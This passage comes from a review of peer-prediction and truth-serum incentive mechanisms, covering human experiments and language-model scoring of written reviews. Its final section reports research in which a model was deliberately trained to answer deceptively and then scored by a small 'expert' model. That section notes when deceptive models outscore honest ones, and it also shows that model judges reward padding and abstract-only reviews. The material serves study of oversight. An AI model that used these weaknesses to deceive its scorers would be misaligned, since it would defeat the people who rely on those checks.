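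For a payer who relies on agreement, the more important question is whether reviewers of the same paper became more alike in their judgments, which was not among the main outcomes. There is some indirect evidence that they did not, because papers' average scores were slightly less spread out under the looser policy than under the ban. Heavy reliance on the same assistants should have made the scores for a given paper move together, and so spread the averages further apart. But a text classifier judged only 48% of reviews by people randomly assigned to the ban to be human-written, compared with 35% under the looser policy. The experiment therefore compared more use with less, and doesn't show how reviewers would have judged the papers without any assistants.

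### Planted items

Each spot check requires a new trusted verdict. The payer can save money by mixing in items whose answers he already has, often called *golden questions*. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set two requirements for these items. Their answers should be certain, because if careful people split evenly on a question, their answers look like guesses. The golden questions should also look like the ordinary items, or people will take care only with the golden ones.

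The researchers tried this with 90 annotators who were choosing between chatbot answers. Some planted questions were ordinary pairs for which a reward model, a program trained to predict human preferences, predicted the choice with near certainty. Others told the annotator which option to select. Annotators who got all their planted questions right did better on the rest of the batch than those who missed at least one, and the difference was larger when the planted questions looked ordinary. Those questions were therefore better for identifying careful annotators, though the result doesn't show whether they made anyone more careful.

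Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred planted questions, because annotators can find ways to attack the system if there are too few. The payer also needs enough of them to tell careful readers from people who guess. In the running example, this takes about 60 planted arguments, with a 5% chance of error either way. If flawed arguments fooled 60% of readers, it would take about 170.

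Adding questions doesn't always increase effort if the payer gives a bonus to everyone above a threshold. A careful annotator is almost certain to pass a longer test, so she can relax until passing is in doubt again. The payer has to adjust the threshold and the bonus as he adds questions.

Checking becomes much more expensive when experts disagree about the answers. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many expert checks a company would need to tell a fully attentive annotator from one who pays attention to only 80% or 90% of items. On three of four datasets of human preferences, it would need 100 to 500 checks per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions. For an annotator who labels 1,000 items a week, the company might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, but it would then need a way to assess the experts.

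They suggest giving annotators some items twice and checking whether their answers agree. This needs no expert and works even when people legitimately differ. It catches people who answer at random, but it misses a reviewer who judges by length or copies a consistent AI assistant, because either will give the same answer both times.

Planted questions can have the same weakness. If the payer selects those where a reward model's confidence is highest, an AI assistant will probably get them right too, and a reviewer who copies it will pass. To catch her, he needs ordinary-looking questions that he knows the answers to and the assistant gets wrong. For philosophical arguments, he would probably have to make such questions himself.

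## What experiments with people have found

The theorems describe people who work out which report pays best and then make it. Experiments with real people need to test whether honest answers scored higher and whether people changed their answers because of the scores. Both are hard to establish because the experimenter usually can't tell who is being honest either.

### Names that don't exist

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, solved this problem by asking people which items on a list they recognised. The researchers had invented a third of the items, such as the film *School for Dogs*. Anyone who claimed to recognise one of these was lying, careless or mistaken.

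In the first experiment, 133 people in two university laboratories went through 72 items, 24 of them made up. For each item, they said whether they recognised it and predicted how many others would say they did. Some people could win $25 by ranking in the top third on the truth serum's information score, which is high for answers that are more common than people predicted. The researchers didn't show them the formula and told them only that the scoring rewarded honesty, that an MIT professor had invented it, and that the journal *Science* had published it. Everyone else was asked to answer honestly and had a one-in-three chance of winning $25 in a lottery. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to exaggerate.

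The second experiment, with 117 students online, had 60 items, 20 of them invented. This time Weaver and Prelec paid $1.50 per point of information score, showed students their earnings after every answer, and raised the bonus for claiming recognition to 25 cents. The control group got a flat 25 cents per item.

| Payment | Invented items "recognised", first experiment | Invented items "recognised", second experiment | Real items recognised, first experiment | Real items recognised, second experiment |
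|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery or flat fee | 20% | 24% | 58% | 58% |
| Lottery or flat fee, plus bonus for claims | 42% | 55% | 71% | 77% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% | 57% | 54% |
| Truth serum, plus bonus for claims | 14% | 16% | 57% | 56% |

In the first experiment, people in the Bayesian truth serum group scored −0.99 on average when they claimed to know an invented item and +0.34 when they denied knowing it. They made fewer false claims than the control group, even when each claim earned them 10 cents, and spent almost a minute longer on the questionnaire.

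The scores favoured honesty only because most of these people were honest. Weaver and Prelec also calculated serum scores for the people who had received the bonus for claims without the serum. In that group, claiming to know an invented item would have scored higher (+0.23) than denying it (+0.08), because people exaggerated more than they expected others to.

The incentive also failed to reduce some false claims. In the second experiment, 54% of the serum group said they recognised the invented grammatical term "interjunction", about the same share as in the control group. Weaver and Prelec think most of them had "interjection" in mind and sincerely believed they knew the word.

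In another experiment, the researchers compared the serum with a solemn oath to tell the truth. Everyone earned 15 cents for each item they claimed to know. Those who had signed the oath claimed to know 52% of the invented items, and those scored by the serum claimed 21%. Every group had either the oath or the serum, so the experiment can't show whether the oath reduced false claims. But the students in the second experiment who had a larger bonus and no oath made false claims at almost the same rate (55%).

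### The promise or the payment

At least three things could have made people more honest. They may have responded to the payments, believed the promise that honesty would pay, or thought harder about their own answers because they had to predict other people's. In the first experiment, everyone made predictions and nobody saw a score until the end, so the promise is the most likely explanation.

In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec told 27 people only that their earnings would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. They didn't ask for honesty or predictions, but they showed the payment after each answer. These people made fewer and fewer false claims as the survey went on. By the last 15 items they made fewer than either the serum group or the control group from the second experiment, although only the difference from the control group was statistically significant.

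So payments alone can teach people to be honest. But the sample was small, at 27 people, and Weaver and Prelec had fixed the payment for each answer in advance, using the final scores from the second experiment. Participants could not affect what the others earned, so they could not have settled into a dishonest equilibrium.

In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked 3,854 people to toss a coin five times and paid them a cent for every head they reported. In the control group, 43% of the reported tosses were tails. The researchers told the others that an algorithm from MIT would assess their truthfulness and that the top third would get 50 cents, and 47% of this group's reported tosses were tails. In a similar experiment, about 3,000 people rolled a die five times. The serum brought their reports closer to what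 honest reporting would produce, though high numbers were still too common. Raising the control group's pay to match did not make its reports more honest.

The serum gives people no reason to report a coin toss honestly, because a person's own toss tells her nothing about what others will report. The improvement in honesty must therefore have come from what the researchers told people. Frank and colleagues accept that the threat of an honesty-measuring algorithm may explain the result when people can't see their scores, and suggest that the threat of an angry god might work as well.

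The researchers think that visible scores help further. In the dice experiment, one group could see the current score for each number while choosing what to report. Their reported rolls were slightly closer to the honest pattern than those of the group that couldn't see the scores, but the difference was not significant. Visible scores made a clearer difference when people named their own price for completing a quiz. Fewer of the people who saw the scores asked for the maximum of $1 and more asked for 80 cents, but nobody knows what an honest price would have been.

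An experiment on donations also suggests that people respond to the promise of a reward for honesty rather than to the scores themselves. Weaver and Prelec had 114 people vote on whether each of them should give $4 to the National Endowment for the Arts, with the majority deciding for everyone. In the real vote, 44% were in favour, compared with 76% in a hypothetical one. When the vote was hypothetical but the researchers promised to reward honesty, 47% were in favour. Yet in that group, votes in favour scored +0.35 and votes against scored −0.10. The promise had apparently moved people towards the answer that earned less, which they could not have known because they hadn't seen the scores.

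The promise doesn't always work so well. Lehmann describes a similar experiment by Barrage and Lee (2010), in which 40% of students voted for a real donation and 81% for a hypothetical one. With the serum, 66% voted for the hypothetical donation. Warning students beforehand about the bias in hypothetical votes worked just as well. Lehmann uses the term *intimidation method* for promising to reward honesty without explaining how, and he considers it effective. He argues that most experiments on the truth serum actually test this method.

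### Sensitive and philosophical questions

These mechanisms are most needed when nobody can tell how many answers are false. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling*, John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed over 2,000 psychologists about ten questionable research practices. They told some that the serum would reward truthful answers, and gave them a link to Prelec's paper. Because the survey was anonymous, the payments went to charity. This group admitted to slightly more practices than the others did, and the difference was larger for practices the psychologists considered harder to defend.

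We would expect this if the incentive helped people overcome embarrassment, since they have more reason to hide the less defensible practices. But no one could check the admissions. The serum can still reward honest admissions when some people lie, if everyone foresees the same amount of lying. Lehmann therefore goes too far in arguing that it can't have been rewarding honesty, on the grounds that it requires everyone else to be honest and the survey itself asked how many offenders would admit what they had done. Lehmann's more serious objection is that the serum treats a psychologist's own conduct as her only private evidence about her colleagues' conduct, although most psychologists have also worked in other people's laboratories and heard the gossip.

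The experiments closest to judging philosophical arguments come from experimental philosophy, which studies what ordinary people think about philosophical questions. An earlier study by Schoenegger found that the serum changed people's answers to four of seven such questions. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the study with 706 people in the UK, after publishing their analysis plan. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements on topics such as determinism, the permissibility of torture and the correspondence theory of truth. The researchers divided them into four groups to separate the possible causes of the change in answers.

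- The first group received a flat fee of £1.15.
- The second could also win a £1 bonus, which the researchers said would go to the third of participants with the highest "quality scores".
- The third predicted other people's answers to each question while answering it, with no bonus.
- The fourth did the same, and the researchers told them about the serum and promised £1 to the top third.

The first two groups also made predictions, but only after giving all their own answers. This kept the task the same length for every group without influencing those answers.

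The serum group did not differ significantly from the flat-fee group on any of the seven questions, though on one the p-value was 0.007006, just above the threshold of 0.007. A few other comparisons were significant. For example, people who made predictions while answering differed from the flat-fee group on the question about the correspondence theory of truth, which might mean that predicting made them reconsider. But none of the differences between groups remained significant in a test that allowed for chance variation in both groups. The study could have missed small effects. Even a large effect would have shown only that answers changed, since no one knows what an honest set of answers would look like.

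In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people in six English-speaking countries whether they agreed with ten statements that they might be embarrassed to endorse, such as that some groups of people are simply inferior to others. They expected the serum to make people franker and so more likely to agree, but it lowered agreement. On a scale from 10 to 50, the average agreement score was about 23 with the serum and 25 without it. Everyone made predictions, so making predictions can't explain the difference. Giving some participants their first bonus halfway through, to prove that the researchers would really pay, had no effect.

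Neville and Williams suggest that people who thought an algorithm was judging them may have tried harder to look good. Or some of the disagreement may have been honest. For instance, people may agree by reflex that the young are more productive at work, then change their minds when they think about it. The researchers can't tell which happened. Either way, a promise to reward honesty does not reliably bring out embarrassing opinions.

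### Players who could see what paid

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction on people who knew exactly how it worked. They recruited players online for a game in which a group of children visits a house on Halloween. The house gives out M&M's and gummy bears, and it is equally likely to be one where 20% of the sweets are M&M's or one where 70% are. Each child gets one sweet in secret and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays her according to what she and the others say.

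Almost 2,000 people took part. The players saw the whole payment table and had to pass a quiz before starting. They played 20 or 30 rounds with the same partners, and after each round they could see what the others had claimed. Each player received $1 plus her average earnings per round.

| Payment rule | Pay per round if all are honest | Pay per round if players coordinate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
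| Three players, one peer each, highest pay for matching on M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 if all say "M&M" | 46% of games ended with everyone saying "M&M" |
| Three players, one peer each, equal pay for any match | $0.98 | $1.50 if all say the same | 36% of games ended with everyone saying "gummy bear" |
| Four players, unanimity unstable | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | Fewer than 5% of games settled on this plan, and none on honesty |
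| Four players, low pay for unanimity | $0.50 | $0.15 if all say the same | Fewer than 2% of games ended in unanimity, and none in honesty |
| Flat pay, playing alone | $0.90 | No partners | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

Under the first rule, a player who has a gummy bear earns about 33 cents more by saying so, provided her peers are honest. Lying pays more once 21% of her peers always say "M&M", and a third of the players did so in every round. If the rest were honest, a player with a gummy bear would average about 88 cents by saying "M&M" and 70 cents by telling the truth. By the end, players had settled on honesty in at most 5% of the games.

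Honesty was also an equilibrium under the second rule, output agreement, because when a player had an M&M, there was a 59% chance that her peer had one too. But 55% of all sweets were gummy bears, and in the exit survey players said they had deliberately settled on reporting the more common kind.

The fourth rule followed a design that Jurca and Faltings proposed to prevent collusion, and it pays most when exactly two of three peers agree with the player. It discouraged unanimous answers but did not lead players to answer honestly instead. By the end, about a quarter of players were reporting "M&M" regardless of which candy they had, and players earned slightly more on average than they would have if everyone had been honest.

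These players responded to the incentives, which led most of them to report dishonestly. The flat-pay group was more honest, but its members also played alone and had no one to imitate. The researchers had also told all players that a false claim was acceptable, and the fixed groups made coordination easier.

Gao, Mao and colleagues point out that honesty took no effort in their game, and that peer prediction may be more useful when honesty requires effort. Flat pay would certainly do worse if players had to work to find out which sweet they had. But players would also be more tempted to coordinate, because they could skip the work by always saying "M&M".

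### Paying for effort

An experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee did measure effort. It tested *peer betting*, a relative of the Bayesian market in which a person's answer commits her to a bet on what others will answer. In the design Lehmann describes, participants had to guess which of two boxes of coloured marbles the researchers had selected. They could guess straight away or first do an unpaid task to see a marble drawn from the selected box. People whose bets depended on the right answer did the most extra tasks, those whose bets depended on others' answers did fewer, and those paid a flat fee did the fewest. People who did more tasks guessed more accurately.

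The ranking agrees with the theory, in which scoring against a peer gives a weaker incentive than scoring against the truth. The researchers explained the payments in full and never hinted that honesty was the best strategy, so such a hint can't explain the result. In a second study, peer betting led people to admit to 10% more violations of infectious disease guidance. But when Baillon, Tereick and Wang tested a Bayesian market, which works in much the same way, people were no more truthful than when paid a flat fee.

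Karger and colleagues, who asked forecasters about COVID-19 policies, wanted a method for questions that need research. Their *reciprocal scoring* has four steps.

1. The payer divides the forecasters at random into two groups.
2. Each person submits a forecast.
3. The payer finds the median forecast of each group.
4. He pays the members of a group more, the closer their median is to the other group's.

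This is output agreement between groups. A median combines what many people know, so a forecaster has more reason to treat the other group's median as a stand-in for the truth than to treat a single peer's forecast that way. In the running example, most careful readers of a flawed argument find the flaw, so the median forecast in each of two large groups will be a 79% chance of a flaw. But if the argument has a new kind of flaw that only 20% of readers find, both medians will be 35%, and everyone will be paid in full even though most of them missed the flaw. A lazy member can also leave the work to the rest of her group, because one forecast rarely moves a median.

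The main experiment tested a simpler version. According to Lehmann, 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts each. One group got flat pay, another earned more for being accurate, and a third earned more for predicting the forecasts of a separate team of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The third group was significantly more accurate than the group on flat pay. It was almost as accurate as the group paid for accuracy, and it spent as much time and consulted as many sources.

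Lehmann notes that participants probably expected the superforecasters to be close to the truth, and closer than they were themselves. The superforecasters also had a reason to be accurate, because the researchers scored them against the actual outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people will work to match a trusted panel, so it resembles a spot check more than two groups of equals scoring each other. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters scored each other on how various policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but no one can tell whether those medians were right.

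Lehmann reviews a few other trials in more realistic settings. Versions of the peer truth serum slightly improved students' grading of one another's work in a real class and the quality of the data online workers reported about themselves. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) compared a prediction market that settles at its own final price with an ordinary one and found them equally accurate. But so few participants passed the comprehension check that many may not have realised which kind of market they were in.

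### Scores that are fair to individuals

A mechanism can reward careful work on average and still score individuals unfairly. Burrell and Schoenebeck (*Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, 2022) propose judging mechanisms by how well each person's score reflects the quality of that person's reports, which they call *measurement integrity*. This matters to a student whose grade depends on the score, or to a reviewer who may lose her job over it.

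Luck affects the scores in the running example considerably. Suppose the payer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task scheme and compares each reviewer with one honest peer, using all the unrelated pairs of arguments. A careful reader outscores someone who guesses at random only about 71% of the time over 20 arguments, and about 89% of the time over 100. Two careful readers are harder to tell apart. If one judges 70% of arguments correctly and the other 65%, the better one gets the higher score only about 62% of the time over 100 arguments. If the payer could score them against an answer key instead, the better one would get the higher score about 78% of the time.

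Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated peer grading with artificial graders and with real data. Most of the mechanisms they tested had little measurement integrity in their original form, and those that had the most were easy to game. Adding a statistical model of graders' mistakes improved both measurement integrity and resistance to gaming in some mechanisms. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes applied several mechanisms to three million assessments from online courses and found that scores varied less under Correlated Agreement than under the others. Neither study shows how graders would behave if these scores determined their grades.

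Among people paid by their scores in the second experiment on invented names, the correlation between a person's total information score and her rate of false claims was −0.60. Three people had far lower totals than the rest, and all three had made many false claims. Weaver and Prelec suggest that a researcher could improve the data by dropping such people. But these totals came from 60 quick questions, and few reviewers will judge 60 philosophical arguments before someone has to decide whether to keep those reviewers.

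### Whether people must understand the rule

Lehmann reviews more than 25 mechanisms and finds the evidence for their effect on honesty "limited and generally weak". He cannot yet recommend them for science, policy or business. He mainly blames their complexity, arguing that a payment rule can't influence what people report if they don't understand how their reports affect their pay. He wants researchers to develop simpler mechanisms and test them on a large scale. The study by Neville and Williams, which appeared a few months after the May 2025 version of his review, gives no reason to be more optimistic.

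Weaver and Prelec, by contrast, think people need to believe that honesty pays but don't need to know why, and that details could confuse them or encourage them to game the system. The Halloween players, who could see the whole payment table, are a good example of such gaming. Danz and colleagues likewise found that people reported their beliefs most truthfully when they didn't know their exact chances of winning.

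A bare promise that honesty pays best may be false, because it holds only if other people are honest and the mechanism's assumptions are met, and the payer can't guarantee either. Lehmann cites a survey in which experts forecast energy prices. Those who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25% earned a high score, as did those who expected a rise of more than 50%, but those who chose the range in between scored below zero. An expert who honestly held the middle view would have scored higher by lying. Lehmann warns that people who discover such results may stop trusting the payer. A payer could also make the promise without using any mechanism and hand out the bonuses at random.

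Choice-matching and peer betting are both meant to be easier to understand than the serum, but in separate studies people paid by these methods reported understanding the task less well than people on flat pay. Even so, participants in the marble experiment worked harder when their pay depended on their peers. They may have needed to understand only how the bets paid, not why honesty was an equilibrium.

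An explanation may make less difference to people who do the same job repeatedly. The 27 people who knew nothing about the serum learned from their payments within 60 questions, and many of the Halloween players found a better-paid strategy within 20 rounds. Reviewers who regularly see what they earn will probably also learn which strategies earn more, whatever the payer has told them.

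## Scoring written reviews and the answers of language models

The mechanisms described so far pay for a verdict, a number or a ranking. But a payer who learns only that an argument is "flawed" doesn't know whether the reviewer found an equivocation or a missing step, and has no specific objection to pass on to the author. Two reviewers who both say "flawed" may even have found different flaws, one of them imaginary. Their written reasons would show this, and two reviewers are much less likely to give the same reason by luck than the same verdict.

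Peer prediction requires knowing how often one report occurs together with another. The payer cannot count this for written reviews, because no two are the same, and no reviewer can predict what share of her peers will write a given paragraph. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) took the missing probabilities from a language model, which generates text by estimating how likely each next word is.

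### How probable is the peer's review?

Their mechanism works as follows for two reviewers of the same argument.

1. A language model rewrites both reviews in a standard format, which removes differences in style and summaries of the work.
2. The payer puts the first reviewer's text into a prompt that asks a model for a second reviewer's judgments of the same work.
3. He doesn't let the model write anything. He feeds it the peer's actual review and records the probability it gives to each word in turn.
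4. He multiplies these probabilities together. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of the result.

This is Miller and colleagues' original method with a language model in place of the known prior. The payer can also subtract the log-probability that the model gives the peer's review without the reviewer's as input. Her score is then how much her review raises the log-probability of the peer's, and her incentives don't change.

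Suppose the peer's whole review is the objection that an argument uses "same person" in two senses. Given no other review, the model might assign that text a probability of one in a million. If the reviewer makes the same objection in other words, her review might raise the probability to one in a thousand, and she scores ln 1,000, or 6.9 points. If she says only that some premises seem doubtful, her review might raise it to two in a million, and she scores ln 2, or 0.7 points.

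These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models. Instead, the payer can have a model split the peer's review into separate judgments and rate how strongly the review being scored contradicts or supports each one, from −3 to 3. He adds up the ratings as if they were gains in log-probability. Lu and colleagues concede that this is a rough substitute.

Careful, honest reviewing is provably an approximate equilibrium if the language model predicts well enough. If its predictions score at most ε points lower than perfect ones would, a reviewer can gain at most ε points by misreporting what she found. Suppose a careful reading adds 2 points to her score compared with a skim, and takes an extra $20 of her time. The payer must offer $10 per point to cover that time, and at that rate an ε of 0.5 could make a false report worth up to $5 more than an honest one. But measuring ε would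 require the true probability of every possible review, which nobody knows.

### No credit for restating the paper

A review can help predict another review of the same paper without containing any criticism, and an AI assistant can write pages of such text. For example, if one review mentions that the paper proposes a new machine learning algorithm, phrases such as "loss function" become more likely in the other.

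The second version of the mechanism therefore adds a summary of the work, such as its abstract, to the prompt. Suppose a peer's review of an argument about personal identity mentions teleportation. Without the abstract, a restatement of the argument might raise the probability of that word from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which earns 4.6 points. If the abstract mentions teleportation, the probability is already about 1 in 100, and the restatement earns nothing. An objection that the abstract doesn't suggest still earns its full score.

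Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme for paying for expertise asks people to report separately what they can learn with little effort. Reviewers don't have to do this here, because the payer already has the abstract. In theory, a reviewer who only skims the paper then earns no more than one who doesn't read it at all, provided the abstract contains exactly what a skimming reviewer would learn.

Lu and colleagues tested both versions on 911 reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine learning conference. They chose 2020 because few reviewers then had an AI system to write their reviews. The first version's scores fell on average when the researchers swapped a review for a review of a different paper, or deleted every other sentence. This version detected swapped reviews more reliably than a score based on the reviewers' numerical ratings. They then replaced human reviews with ones that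 GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written from the papers.

| Replacement | Abstract in the prompt? | Average drop in score | Standard deviation of the drop | Human review scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 review | No | 10.0 | 19.3 | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 review | Yes | 9.2 | 14.2 | 74% |
| GPT-4 review | No | 2.9 | 20.5 | 56% |
| GPT-4 review | Yes | 5.4 | 14.7 | 64% |

The last column follows from the two before it if the drops are normally distributed, as they roughly were. A single score is weak evidence of who wrote a review. To have a 95% chance that the human reviews score higher than GPT-4's, the payer would have to average scores over about 135 reviews without the abstract, or 20 with it.

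The researchers assumed that the human reviews were better than GPT-4's. The reviewers also did not know their reviews would be scored this way. The test therefore shows that the score can detect damaged or shallow text, but it does not show that people would read more carefully to earn a higher score.

### Padding and rephrasing

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, turns the idea into a measure for comparing language models. The measure, called GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information), is the gain in log-probability described above. Without the subtraction, a long or unusual peer review would unfairly lower the score of whoever was matched with it. The peer's review doesn't have to be correct or complete. A variant called GEM-S includes the abstract.

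Asking a strong language model to grade each review worked slightly better than GEM or GEM-S on ordinary reviews. An instructor had graded students' reviews of 30 project proposals, and the rank correlation with those grades was 0.54 for GPT-4o, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.43 for GEM. Without the step that standardises the wording, GEM's correlation was 0.30.

GPT-4o did much worse when the researchers altered reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2023. The table gives the change in average scores, in standard deviations.

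| Change to the review | GPT-4o as judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Delete every other sentence and let GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| Substitute a review that a model wrote from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Have GPT-4o rephrase it | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Have Llama 3.1 rephrase it | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
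| Add meaningless padding | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o gave higher marks to reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract than to reviews by people who had the whole paper. It also gave higher marks to reviews padded with empty sentences, which were the same in every review. Such sentences can't help predict what a peer wrote about the paper, so they shouldn't raise a review's GEM score.

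Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues also used GEM to compare models with human reviewers. Several large models scored above the human average, even with the abstract in the prompt. When the researchers added a summary of the strengths and weaknesses stated in the paper, the human reviewers scored highest. They suspect that models list the limitations a paper admits to, while people don't. Someone paying for reviews of philosophical arguments would have the same problem, since philosophers usually raise and answer objections to their own arguments. Unless the summary included those objections, the payer would pay reviewers for copying them.

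### Comparing text with a trusted review

Language models can also make spot checks work for text. *ElicitationGPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) uses them to score a student's review of a classmate's homework against the instructor's review.

1. A language model reads the instructor's reviews of many submissions to one assignment and lists the points they raise, such as whether the base case of a proof is correct.
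2. The payer counts how often the instructor's opinion on each point is positive, which gives him a prior.
3. The model marks each point in the student's review as positive, negative or not mentioned.
4. The payer scores these marks against the instructor's with a proper scoring rule.

Suppose the base case is right in 80% of submissions. A student who says it is wrong earns 1 if the instructor agrees and 0.375 otherwise. One who says it is right earns 0.625 if the instructor agrees and 0 otherwise. Silence earns 0.5, which is also the average for guessing either way without reading. (The paper's definition has the 0.375 and the 0 the other way round, apparently by mistake, since a student could then beat 0.5 by approving every base case.)

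Wu and Hartline prove that honesty is best if the model reads reviews perfectly and students either know the truth about a point or know nothing. By a second theorem, a student who hasn't looked at the homework can't score higher on average than she would by writing "I don't know", even if the model misreads reviews and she words hers to exploit that. However the model interprets her text, it produces a fixed set of marks, and no fixed set scores higher on average than the prior when the submission is a random draw from the same pool. The second theorem doesn't cover a student who skims the homework first.

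The method has a crude defence against signals that take little effort to observe. It can score only the two topics on which the instructor makes the most distinct points, which tends to exclude comments on length or clarity. In three university courses, with 628 reviews by 59 students, the text scores agreed with the instructor's marks for reviewing better than scores based on students' numerical ratings did. The text scores also tracked students' overall grades more closely than those marks did. But the researchers scored existing reviews, so this test doesn't show how students would respond to the scores either.

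Homework is a favourable case because students keep making the same mistakes. A payer could list the usual errors in a hundred induction proofs, but a hundred philosophical arguments on different subjects might have little in common except their form.

*Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) develops this approach by choosing the proper scoring rule that best matches the scores an instructor or a model acting as judge would give. It warns that a model asked to score reviews directly may favour fabricated comments.

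In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the whole family of measures on seven datasets of reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They made texts worse in six ways and tried to inflate their scores in six others, such as hedging or exaggerating every claim. As before, models acting as judges matched human ratings best but were easy to manipulate. Measures based on shared information were much harder to manipulate.

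The best new measure compares texts statement by statement. In one version, a model finds the share of statements in a peer's review that the reviewer's text supports. It then does the same with a review of an unrelated item, and the payer subtracts the second share from the first. A reviewer whose text supports half of the peer's statements and a tenth of the unrelated ones scores 0.4. The subtraction serves the same purpose as in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme. A remark such as "the conclusion needs more support" fits almost any review, so it earns nothing overall.

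Xu, Lu and colleagues prove that rewording a review can add at most 2ε to its expected score if the measure is always within ε of the true shared information. They call this condition strong because it must hold even for strange texts designed to exploit the measure. The proof also covers only changes made without new information about the work. A reviewer who adds an AI assistant's comments on the paper to her own has new information, and if her peers use the same assistant, those comments will raise her score.

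### When the scoring model makes the same mistake

A payer who uses a language model to grade reviews relies on its assessment of the argument. The model will probably give a good grade to a bad objection that it would have generated itself.

Measures such as GEM depend on the probability the scoring model gives to what the peer writes, so they pay reviewers less for a shared mistake if the model is prone to it too. Suppose reviewers often complain that a certain argument begs the question, though it doesn't. A model prone to the same mistake might put the chance of this complaint appearing in the peer's review at 60% before it processes the reviewer's own review, and 80% afterwards. If the peer does make the complaint, the reviewer gains ln(0.80/0.60), or 0.29 points. With a model that initially gives the complaint a low probability, the chance might rise from 2% to 50%, and the reviewer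 would gain 3.2 points.

He could exploit this by asking an assistant for its own review and adding that review to the summary. Reviewers would then earn little for copying the assistant, whether or not it was right. Zhang, Pang and colleagues adjust verdicts for the same reason. The measure from Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues has no such correction, and they warn that it could rank GPT-4o above everyone else if every reviewer submitted GPT-4o's reviews.

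More damage is done when the scoring model misses a flaw that most readers also miss. The model rewrites each review before scoring it, and it might turn a precise objection about two senses of "person" into a complaint about unclear terms. It might also fail to match two objections that make the same point in different words, so two reviewers who both found the flaw may earn nothing for it. A reviewer who is alone in finding it does even worse. Her objection lowers the probability the model gives to her peer calling the argument convincing, so she loses points if he does.

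### Language models scoring one another

The same scores can evaluate language models, whose developers also need honest answers to questions they can't check. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) have several models answer a question. A separate model, the "expert", estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer, and the second model's score is the increase. The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score.

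The first theorem shows that if all the models share a prior, honest answers and predictions form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher payoff. The second theorem allows priors to differ within limits, as long as they are random draws from one population. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts.

The theorem requires many participants and experts. Suppose that seeing one answer never changes the probability of another by more than a factor of 2.7, that priors differ by no more than the same factor, and that a gain of 0.1 points from lying is acceptable. To be 95% sure of the result on a question with four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free-form answers of about a thousand characters, it requires about 1.6 million. Smaller groups may be enough in practice, but the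 experiments used only a few participants and often a single expert, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

The researchers used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects, including mathematics, law and philosophy. In one experiment they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This restored most of its lost accuracy and worked better than training on the opinions of a judge with 7 billion parameters. However, three of the four models that supplied the answers for comparison were honest.

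The method generally became better at detecting deception as the size gap between the participants and the expert grew, and it still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. A model acting as judge did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that an expert that can't solve a problem must rely on the answer it has just read, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive one misleads it more. The pattern has exceptions. An expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter model above the deceptive version on 80% of questions, but a 3-billion-parameter expert did so for a 7-billion-parameter model on only 44%.

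Detecting instructed deception is also different from recognising correct answers. The next table shows how scores for individual answers correlated with whether they were correct.

| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
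| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, but that can't explain why some are negative. One possible reason is that a capable expert already expects the right answer, so reading it adds little.

Averaging scores within each subject raised the correlation with accuracy to 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but the correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that priors differ less in the sciences, which would make philosophical arguments among the least suitable things to score this way.

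The method's results also depend on how many participants are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones once they made up two of the four participants. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher at that point, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

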